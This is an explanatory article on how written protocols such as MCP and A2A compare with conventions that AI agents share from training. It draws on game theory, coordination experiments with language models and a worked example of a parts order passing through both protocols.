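# Can published communication protocols replace the conventions AI agents pick up from shared training?

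## Coordination, conventions and what a written protocol adds

AI agents are programs, most of them now built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as calling other software, sending messages, editing files or steering vehicles. Two agents working on one task have to settle many small matters the same way, including which unit a number is in, which step comes first, and which agent waits while the other moves. They may do this through implicit conventions, which are unwritten habits that agents share only through similar training or experience. For example, two models that learned from much the same text might both write the year first in a date without being told to. The alternative is an explicit protocol, a written, public set of rules for messages or actions that independent developers can implement. Two prominent ones are the Model Context Protocol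 (MCP), through which AI applications reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents find each other and hand over tasks. How far written rules can replace habit depends on the structure of the coordination problem, which game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists worked out decades before either protocol existed.

### The coordination game

In a coordination game, agents do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a minimal example. Two people, A and B, want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, and neither cares which. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

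| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both cells where they meet are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. Each has a reason to go wherever the other goes, but the payoffs give no reason to choose Luigi's over Fabio's, because the table stays the same if the restaurants' names are swapped. If A goes to one and B to the other, they have miscoordinated, which means they failed because their choices didn't fit together, even though they share a goal and each is competent alone.

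Coordination gets harder as the number of options grows. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win, and standard theory gives no reason to choose one of the 100 over another. People nonetheless often match by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

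### Conventions and focal points

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that people can coordinate without talking because each does his part when he expects the others to do theirs. He first defined a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. His later definition adds that some other regularity would have served too, which makes a convention arbitrary.

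One of Lewis's examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where for years the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, so residents fell into the practice of having the original caller ring back. Both people follow the same rule but act differently, because the rule refers to roles. AI agents face the same kind of problem when one of them must go first, and a rule can settle it only if each agent can tell which role it has.

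Past practice can be read in more than one way, as the telephone case shows. Suppose that yesterday I rang you, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line drops. "I ring back" and "the original caller rings back" both describe what worked yesterday, but today I would ring back under the first rule and you would under the second. Lewis held that every precedent permits innumerable readings, and that people still coordinate because they mostly notice the same ones. Two differently trained agents might not, so a written rule helps by specifying which reading to follow.

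Lewis considered agreement an especially effective way to produce the expectations behind a convention. In his example, four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood agree to each take a different direction. Years later, everyone has forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of the four. Each man still goes his own way because he knows the others will go theirs. Developers can likewise come to follow a successful protocol because everyone else does.

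Implicit conventions among AI agents fit Lewis's definition only loosely. A model that always answers in metric units may have no expectation about its partner. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1975 that this need not matter, because members of an isolated society who believe their language is the only possible one still speak it by convention (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That seems right about the word "convention". In practice, though, an agent that has the habit without the expectation has no reason to switch when it meets a partner with a different habit.

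When people face a new problem and have no precedent to follow, Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), they look for a focal point, an option that stands out in a way each expects the other to notice. He asked an informal sample to name heads or tails and match a partner, and 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where in New York City they would meet a stranger they could not communicate with, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time.

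Those answers came largely from students at Yale in the 1950s. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Steelman, Schelling explained that students at New England's men's and women's colleges used to meet their dates in New York, where every train took them to Grand Central. Later students "almost never give that response". Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax bill without conferring, most split it in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most split it equally.

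Schelling also described the written remedy. A couple who lose each other in a department store have to guess where to meet, until they see a sign advising separated customers to go to the information booth on the ground floor. The sign works because both can see it and each can assume the other has seen it too, even though it has no authority over them and the booth may be a poor place to meet.

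### Common knowledge

That last condition is called common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The further levels matter because a rule gives someone a reason to act only if they expect the other side to act on it. I may know the rule but doubt that you do. Even if I know that you know it, I may suspect that you doubt whether I do, in which case you might hedge, and then I should too.

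Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, used the coordinated attack puzzle to show how hard it is to reach common knowledge by sending messages. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgment. B does not know whether the acknowledgment arrived, so A must acknowledge it in turn. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. If some number of delivered messages were just enough, the sender of the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Its recipient would then have to attack even if it did not arrive, so that message was unnecessary. The same argument eliminates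 each earlier message until there are none, and B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan. No finite exchange can therefore guarantee a joint attack, even if every message is delivered.

The theorem concerns guarantees, and generals who accepted a small risk of attacking alone could act after a few messages. Halpern and Moses also define weaker states of shared knowledge that real networks can reach, such as knowledge that spreads to everyone within a fixed time. Drawing on earlier work by Clark and Marshall, they add that members of a community can share knowledge without exchanging messages. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means before they meet. Similarly, designers can put information into each computer before it joins a network. A published protocol also relies on membership, and it remains uncertain whether a partner actually implements the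 standard, and in which version.

### The chance of a match

If certainty is out of reach, the useful quantity is a probability. Let one agent pick option i with probability pᵢ and the other, independently, with probability qᵢ. They match on option i with probability pᵢqᵢ, and the total chance of a match is the sum over the options:

P(match) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Two agents who choose at random among ten options have a one in ten chance of matching. Aharon and colleagues use a similar measure for groups of people, the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn members chose the same option. For Schelling's result of 36 heads and 6 tails, the index is about 75%, compared with 50% if people had chosen by tossing a coin.

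With two options, X and Y, the cases that matter for protocols are these:

| Situation | First agent picks X | Second agent picks X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same habit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Opposite habits | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Both follow a written rule, "pick X" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90.5% |
| One follows the rule, the other picks at random | 0.95 | 0.50 | 50% |
| One follows the rule, the other has the opposite habit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 14% |

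In the first row, the agents match on X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and on Y with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.82. In the second, each product is 0.09, for a total of 0.18. The written rule gives 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. The same rule, followed equally well, therefore adds 8.5 percentage points where the agents already shared a habit and 72.5 points where their habits clashed. The benefit also depends on how reliably both sides follow the rule. When only one side does, the rule adds nothing with a partner who picks at random and makes a match slightly less likely with a partner who has the opposite habit.

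Small shortfalls also compound. If a job involves ten such choices, all independent, agents that match on each choice 90.5% of the time will match on all ten 37% of the time. At 82% per choice, that falls to 14%.

How reliable a protocol must be depends on how bad a mismatch would be. In the restaurant table, A should go to Luigi's if B is more than 50% likely to be there. Lewis gives another game in which matching on the first option has a payoff of 3 and matching on the second has a payoff of 1. Choosing the first while the partner chooses the second has a payoff of −26, and the reverse mismatch has a payoff of 0. The first option is worth choosing only if the partner is more than 90% likely to choose it. At 80%, a player should choose the second option, giving up the better outcome to avoid the risk of a large loss. A protocol that most partners follow most of the time may be good enough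 for formatting a date but useless for merging into traffic.

The formula assumes that the agents choose independently, but a protocol can coordinate their choices by naming a public signal for both to watch, such as a traffic light. Suppose the two diners prefer different restaurants, and each gets 2 for meeting at their favorite and 1 for meeting at the other. If they randomize separately, using the equilibrium probabilities, they meet four times out of nine and average 2/3 each. If they both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and average 3/2 each.

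### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers measure how much an agent's success depends on private conventions by changing its partner. Self-play tests an agent with a copy of itself, and cross-play tests it with an independently made partner. Self-play can also mean a training method in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. In slightly simplified notation from *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), J(a, b) is the average reward when agent a takes the first seat and agent b the second. The self-play score of a is J(a, a). The cross-play score of a and b is ½[J(a, b) + J(b, a)], which averages over both seating orders. A large drop from self-play to cross-play means that the agents were relying on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

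Agents can do much worse with partners from other training runs than with their own. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn through self-play to swerve left or right to avoid each other. Each training run settles on one side at random, so a robot never hits its own training partner but crashes half the time with a robot from another run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints. Agents trained by one standard method scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. One agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second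 card".

The runs behind the score of 2.52 differed in network design as well as in random seed, the number used to start a program's random choices. A previously published agent, which Hu and colleagues had picked for its good cross-play, scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. Not every task produces a gap. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with themselves. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each task, how much miscoordination a protocol could remove.

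Research on zero-shot coordination already relies on a kind of written agreement. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which designers agree beforehand on a learning rule, implement it separately, and let their agents meet only at the test. Wolski and colleagues examined whether differences in the code would make coordination worse. They built 22 versions of one such rule, dropped the 11 whose agents played poorly even with themselves, and tested the rest in a cooperative game called Yokai. In cross-play, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is some encouraging evidence that a written specification can still work when people implement it independently. But one team wrote all the versions, by varying known settings, and it would be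 a harder test if two companies read an ambiguous sentence differently.

### Four things a protocol can fix

A protocol can specify how messages are delivered, what form they take, what they mean, or which action agents choose, but settling one of these does not settle the others. For example, two warehouse robots from different makers might approach opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one.

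Delivery covers whether messages arrive, in what order, and what the sender does if no acknowledgment comes back. It is the only obstacle in the two generals problem, because the generals understand each other perfectly and want the same thing.

Message form covers the fields of a message and their types. If one robot puts a number in a field called "distance" and the other looks for text in a field called "dist", the exchange fails. A schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must contain, catches such mismatches at once.

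Meaning is harder to check. If one robot sends the number 12 in meters and another reads it as feet, the number arrives in the right field and no error appears until they collide. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) isolates this failure in a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for her partner, Bob, who then names the animal. He gains 10 points for both players if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that the natural reading was dog. The signal arrived intact and in a permitted form. Alice could also have given up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which is the sensible choice when players have no agreed code.

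Even when every message is clear, agents still have to coordinate their actions. Two robots may each know exactly where the other is and still both wait or both go. They could negotiate, but they would then need to settle who proposes first. A rule such as "the robot with the lower serial number goes first" solves the problem if each robot knows both numbers. Sometimes such a rule makes messages unnecessary. Drivers who keep to the right, for example, do not signal to each oncoming car which side they have chosen.

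Even then, the rule leaves some details unspecified. Lewis remarked that no convention determines every detail of behavior, and that a convention about where to meet does not specify whether to walk there or ride. The serial-number rule does not specify how far back the second robot should wait, and if that robot stops in the mouth of the corridor, the first cannot get out.

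## How much convention language models already share

Written rules help most where agents' habits clash, so the value of a protocol such as MCP or A2A depends on how well language models coordinate without such rules. Researchers measure this by having models make choices separately, without exchanging messages, and counting how often the choices are compatible.

### Matching without messages

Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people. The human benchmark came from an experiment published in 2010 by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, with around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham and 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Participants answered under three instructions. In "pick" they chose an option, in "guess" they guessed what a random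 partner would choose, and in "coordinate" both partners were rewarded if their answers matched. The models received nearly the same questions, with "another LLM" as the partner, and answered each one 90 times with the options in three different orders.

The score builds on the coordination index, the chance that two randomly drawn answers agree. If c₁ of the n answers name the first option, c₂ the second, and so on up to option m, then

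CI = [c₁(c₁ − 1) + c₂(c₂ − 1) + … + cₘ(cₘ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The numerator is the number of pairs of answers that agree, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Multiplying the fraction by m, the number of options, gives a normalized index that is about 1 for random answers and m if every answer is the same. On a question with five options, a score of 2 means that two answers match 40% of the time.

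| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, "culture" prompt | Qwen, "culture" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
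| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Without the "culture" prompt, the models' lead over people is largest under "pick", where nobody is trying to match. Under "pick", people follow their own tastes and score little better than chance. When they have a reason to match, they change their answers, and in Nottingham their score rises from 1.20 to 2.18. The models' scores change much less. On a question about prizes, people went from 1.46 under "pick" to 4.33 under "coordinate", mostly by settling on "win money", while the models went from 2.80 to 2.71. Much of what the models have in common therefore seems to come from habits that happen to produce matches, and rather little from adjusting to a partner.

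The Llama and Qwen columns each pool the answers of one model family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed seven models from three families, the models stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam but fell clearly behind in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". Using a single family raised the scores. Some of that gain comes from the measure itself, because with two Qwen models in the pool, about half the pairs match a model with itself. The family scores therefore reflect a mix of self-play and cross-play.

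Aharon and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which works only if the partner thinks of the same reason.

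### Matching with people

The "culture" prompt in the last two columns tells the model that it comes from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and that its partner is a person from the same city. With this prompt, the models matched or outperformed people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, people favored Saturday night, while the models without the prompt split between two answers. With the prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5.

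It had no effect on a question listing Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favored Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. With a different prompt, which recommended the option least like the others, nearly all the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score under "coordinate" was then 2.86, against 2.88 for people. Despite the similar scores, a person who chose Florida would not match a model that chose Ontario.

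Aharon and colleagues measured that problem by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B in one pool. Under the "coordinate" prompt, the mixed pool scored 0.54 lower than the human-only pool in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The "culture" prompt cut these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. That prompt is a small written agreement, since it specifies which population's habits each model should use. It also leaves room for interpretation. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often answered the question about years with 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

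### When a match is risky

In these questions, a player who guesses wrong only misses the prize. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a riskier kind of matching with a four-player Stag Hunt. In each round, every player chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3 points each. Hunting stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three partners also hunt stag is above 30%. If the partners choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag.

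The experiment's heterogeneous groups contained one model from each of four families: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Its coalition groups contained two pairs, each from a single family. Madmoun and Lahlou list only one model per family, so a pair was probably two copies of the same model. The games lasted three rounds, although the prompt specified ten, and players could see everyone's earlier moves. In another version, each player first broadcast one non-binding word and read the other three players' words.

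| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

If the 0% counts individual choices, all four models hunted hare every time. They matched perfectly on the safe option, which pays 3 instead of 10, because they had no reason to expect three strangers to take the risk. The game does not show that different families have clashing habits. Same-family pairs took the risk more often, but their results were erratic, averaging 17.9 points over three rounds with a standard deviation of 11.8. With messages, every player got the full 30.

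The experimenters supplied no code for the messages. "Stag" soon became the standard signal and made up 73% of the words sent in cooperative rounds, while vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. The exchange succeeded over a new channel because all four models already understood, from their common training, an English word that named one of the options.

Messages were less useful when the players' interests conflicted. In a game where each player could keep tokens or pay them into a shared pot, and could pay to punish others, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Players who announced that they would cooperate became targets. Madmoun and Lahlou also report that cooperation rose from 0% to 100% for three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those models played a version of this token game with higher returns,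 so the Stag Hunt result is based on only four models from 2024.

### Matching and tie-breaking

Some tasks require agents to do different things. The two robots in the corridor must not both go, and two agents sharing a list of jobs should not both start with the first. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such tasks with ones that require the same action, using about 53,000 one-shot games. Each of 13 models played with copies of itself, knowing they were copies but unable to send them messages. The experimenters rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination.

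They scored each game against N, the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium where all players use the same strategy. If a is the payoff the copies achieved, O the best possible and W the worst, the score is (a − N)/(O − N) when a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) when a is lower. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome, 0 matches that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst outcome.

In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing the same action, most models scored above 0. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, which are small enough to run on a single machine, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in a two-player stag hunt. In games that rewarded players for choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B and several other small models scored below −0.5, which means they usually chose the same action. Size did not predict success among the small models. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well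 at both kinds of game.

The small models' trouble has a simple mathematical source. Suppose two copies receive exactly the same prompt. However cleverly they reason, both end up with the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ of choosing each option, and they match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²

This sum ranges from 1/m, when all m options are equally likely, to 1, when both copies always choose the same option. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Scene* that two copies therefore choose different options at most 1 − 1/m of the time. With two options, that is at most 50% of the time, and less if the copies share a habit of favoring one. The stronger the habit, the more often the copies match and the less often they can break a tie, which requires different choices. For example, two copies that each choose the same option 90% of the time differ only 18% of the time.

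By the same reasoning, something must have distinguished the copies of each frontier model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 where the copies needed different actions, and copies with identical prompts could hardly score above 0 in such a game. Sinishaw and colleagues blame the small models' collisions on the lack of player numbers, but they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts included those numbers, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would have let the copies avoid collisions, and the frontier models may have been better at finding such a rule.

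Thinking about the partner does not remove the tie. An agent that expects its copy to take the red ball may switch to the blue one, but the copy reasons the same way and switches too. When Yuan and colleagues asked agents to predict each other's next choice, the predictions were right over 90% of the time if the agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time if they had to choose different ones. Hayler and colleagues found that knowing the partner is a copy can even do harm in the cat-and-dog signaling game.

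### What breaks the tie

Yuan and colleagues then tested how much the agents need to differ. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as colored balls. In one version a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in the other only if both chose it in the same step. The prompt told each agent to work out how to divide the labor across the whole team and then take its own part. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

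| How the prompt named the agents | Success when they had to divide targets | Success when they had to choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Identical descriptions | 0.7% | 100% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% |

A single bit, labeling one agent Leader and the other Follower, was nearly enough for them to divide the targets, but only when combined with the instruction about dividing the work. With ordinary prompting in one of the scenarios, the labeled agents never divided all the targets at temperature zero. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't assign targets to them, so both chose the same target, collided, and revised their choices in the same way.

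Randomness can separate copies too. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors following a fixed procedure cannot break symmetry. Private randomness helps a little. With identical descriptions, raising the temperature to 1 increased Yuan and colleagues' success rate from 0.7% to 11.3%. Randomness works much better if the agents can see each other's random numbers. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026, *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*) trained agents on a game with two actions that rewarded the players only if they chose differently. Agents without random numbers succeeded about half the time. When each agent drew a number, showed it to the other and acted according to which was higher, they succeeded every time. But this requires a channel for the numbers and a common rule for using them, which already amounts to a small protocol.

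Sometimes a shared rule can give agents different roles because their situations already differ. In the Bargaining Table game, two players have squares at different places on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs. Each separately assigns every disc to one of the players. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues compared the play of language models with recorded games between students. Pairs of students earned 51.5 points in total, compared with about 61 when a model took either seat. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. Both players can follow that rule and get different discs, much as Oberlin's telephone rule gave the two callers different parts.

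### How far the shared habit stretches

Shared training gives models a strong tendency to pick the same option from the same display, and this can happen even when the models come from different companies. With ordinary prompting, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B chose the same targets in 96.7% of episodes. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one copy with Google's Gemma-4-26B, the rate was 98.7%. It fell to 78% when the replacement was the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so a partner from the same family was not always a better match. A protocol would have little room to improve agreement on simple choices like these.

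The habit depends heavily on the display, however. Yuan and colleagues next showed one of the two copies the same targets in reverse order. Because each agent took the target at the top of its own list, success at choosing the same targets fell from 96.7% to zero, while success at dividing them rose from 40.7% to 94.7%. Independently built agents may well receive the same items in different orders, since one developer's software might sort files by name and another's by date. Whether the agents chose the same item would then depend on a sort order that neither developer set with coordination in mind.

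The agents did much better when their prompt told them to work from an order that both could reconstruct. With one list reversed, they still chose the same targets in 93.3% of episodes, often by sorting the names alphabetically. Most of the remaining failures came at the first step, before either agent had any evidence of which order the other was using. A written rule could name the order in advance, so that the agents wouldn't have to choose it separately.

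## What MCP and A2A specify, step by step

Under an existing MCP rule, a server should list its tools in the same order every time, so two agents that connect to it see the same list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives efficiency as the reason, since a stable order lets applications reuse a stored copy. The rule also removes one of the differences that made Yuan and colleagues' agents choose different targets. But an agent connected to several servers still has to merge their lists somehow. If two servers each offer a tool named "search", the application should also tell them apart, perhaps with a prefix, and developers may choose different prefixes.

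### How MCP connects a model to its tools

MCP involves a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers the host data or actions, and it can run on the same machine or another one. The host creates a separate client to manage its connection to each server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview, a server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the model can call, resources are data the application can read, and prompts are reusable templates for instructing a model. For instance, a database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes how the database is organized, and a prompt with examples of how to use the tool.

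All messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older standard in which one program asks another to run a named method. A request contains the method's name, its parameters and an ID, and the response repeats the ID so the client can match the two. Only clients send requests. If a server needs more input, such as a username, it replies that input is required, and the client resends the original request with the input included.

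Since the version released on July 28, 2026, MCP has required each request to stand alone. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids a server to infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection. Each request must therefore include the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports, and the server must reject a request that omits either. A server that doesn't support the version replies with the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one they share.

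Anything that has to last from one request to the next needs an explicit label. A shopping tool might create a basket and return the label "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model must pass back whenever it adds an item. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the change, reports that this had worked better than hidden session data because the model can see the label and carry it between tools. The model can also lose the label or confuse it with another, so the new design depends on the model to do some of the bookkeeping.

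A client can begin by asking a server which versions and features it supports. The reply can include plain-language instructions for the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) shows. The client then requests the list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema. The schemas are written in JSON Schema, a published language for describing data. In one sample weather tool, the location is required and the units are optional, with metric as the default. This default is a written convention, so an agent that omits the units gets metric even if it would usually assume other units.

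Software can check data against a schema but needs a model to interpret a description. Another sample weather tool's output schema defines the temperature as a number, with the description "Temperature in celsius". As with the warehouse robots' meters and feet, a Fahrenheit reading of 72 would pass the check, and the model would have to notice that it was implausible in Celsius.

### How A2A hands over a task

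A2A covers work that one agent gives to another without seeing the other's memory, tools or plans. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent that makes the request the client, and the one that does the work the server, or remote agent. These roles distinguish the two agents much as the labels "Leader" and "Follower" distinguished Yuan and colleagues' copies. The remote agent opens the task, numbers it and reports on its progress. But the roles apply only within one exchange, so if two agents each delegate the same job to the other, both requests are valid.

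A client usually starts with the remote agent's Agent Card, a document that describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the card sits at a fixed address on the agent's website. The card lists the agent's technical interfaces in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. Following the remote agent's order settles a small coordination game, since the standard interfaces must all be functionally equivalent but both agents have to use the same one.

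The card specifies what the agent does much more loosely. In Ghumare's sample cards, each skill has a name, a description, tags and examples, and some skills also list the kinds of input and output they handle, such as text. Other agents read these entries to decide where to send work, and Ghumare considers the examples closer to product copy than to documentation.

An A2A message consists of parts, each of which holds text, raw data, a web address or structured data. The remote agent can answer a simple request with a message. For anything longer, it opens a task, which is a unit of work with an ID, a state and a history. The task's outputs, such as documents or images, are called artifacts. The table lists the possible task states, with definitions from Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation where available.

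| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has received the task | Yes |
| Working | The agent is doing the task | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Yes, after an answer |
| Authentication required | The agent needs someone to log in | Yes, after the login |
| Completed | The agent has finished | No |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
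| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | No |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to do the task | No |

A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. If a client sends another message to a task that has ended, it gets an error.

### One order through both protocols

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent needs pump seals from a supplier's agent it has never dealt with. Its user has asked for 20 units "by 04/05/2027". The deadline is May 4 if the day is written first, but April 5, 29 days earlier, if the month is.

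The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card. A2A specifies where the card is, which fields it has and how to connect. The card lists a skill described as "order parts from our catalog", and the purchasing agent has to infer whether that covers binding orders or only quotes.

It then sends a message with a single text part: "Please supply 20 units of seal K7 by 04/05/2027." A2A specifies the fields around this sentence, including a message ID and a marker for which side sent it. But any sentence would be valid, so the supplier's agent has to work out what this one means. It must decide whether the date is 4 May or 5 April, whether a unit is one seal or one of the supplier's boxes of ten, and whether the seals have to arrive or only leave the warehouse by the deadline.

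The supplier's agent opens a task and reports its state as "working". The purchasing agent now has an ID it can use to ask about progress. It can't tell from the "working" state whether the supplier has accepted the order, because A2A lets an agent reject a task after starting on it.

To check its stock, the supplier's agent uses MCP to request a list of tools and finds one called "check_stock", whose schema requires a part number, a whole-number quantity, and a date in year-month-day order. MCP requires the call to match the tool's name exactly and the server to validate the arguments. The model has to convert the buyer's date, 04/05/2027, into either 2027-05-04 or 2027-04-05, both of which are valid. The schema forces the model to provide an unambiguous date, but that date may be wrong because the model had to guess which one the buyer meant.

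The tool's result lists 14 seals in stock and 30 more due on April 20. If the server has published an output schema, the result must conform to it. The supplier's agent still has to infer whether the 14 seals are free or promised to another customer. Checking the stock also doesn't reserve it. To hold the seals, the supplier would need another tool that makes a reservation and returns a label for it.

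The agent's next step depends on how it read the date. If the deadline is May 4, the supplier can deliver all 20 seals. If it is April 5, only 14 will be ready, and the agent has to decide what to do about the other six. It could set the task to "input required" and ask, confirm an order for 14, or reject the task. A2A permits all three and specifies how to ask so that the question stays attached to the right task. *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives an example of a booking agent that uses "input required" to ask how many travelers are flying. The booking agent can detect that a number is missing, but the supplier's agent has a date that looks complete, so it may not recognize that it needs to ask.

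A misread date is easier to discover when the supplier's agent reads it as too early. If the buyer meant May 4 and the agent reads April 5, it will probably mention the shortage, and the buyer can correct the date. If the buyer meant April 5 and the agent reads May 4, it confirms all 20 seals, and neither side has a reason to question the date. Every message is valid and the task is marked completed, but the seals may arrive up to 29 days late.

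The supplier's agent finishes by returning an artifact that confirms the order and marking the task "completed." That state is final under A2A, so the purchasing agent can no longer cancel the task or add a change of address. But A2A doesn't define what must have happened to the seals before a task is marked completed. One supplier's agent might complete the task when it books the order, and another when the factory signs for the delivery.

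| What the standards fix | What a model must infer |
|---|---|
| Where the Agent Card is and how to connect | Whether the skill covers binding orders or only quotes |
| The fields of a message and the kinds of part it can contain | Whether 04/05/2027 is April 5 or May 4 |
| The type of each tool argument | Whether "20 units" means 20 seals or 20 boxes |
| The task's ID and its possible states | Whether "working" means that the supplier has accepted the order |
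| The form of the stock tool's result, if it has an output schema | Whether the 14 seals are free to sell |
| How the supplier's agent asks a question | Whether a partial order is acceptable, and whether to ask |
| That a completed task accepts no more messages | Whether "completed" means booked, shipped or delivered |

### Where two correct implementations can differ

Even in the left-hand column, some rules are more binding than others. Both specifications mark the difference with the capitalized words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. An implementation has to follow a MUST, can depart from a SHOULD if it has a good reason, and is free to ignore a MAY. Other systems can therefore rely only on the MUST rules. For example, an MCP server that publishes an output schema MUST return results that fit it, but the rule that clients check those results is only a SHOULD. If the server has a bug and the client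 skips the check, a malformed result can reach the model.

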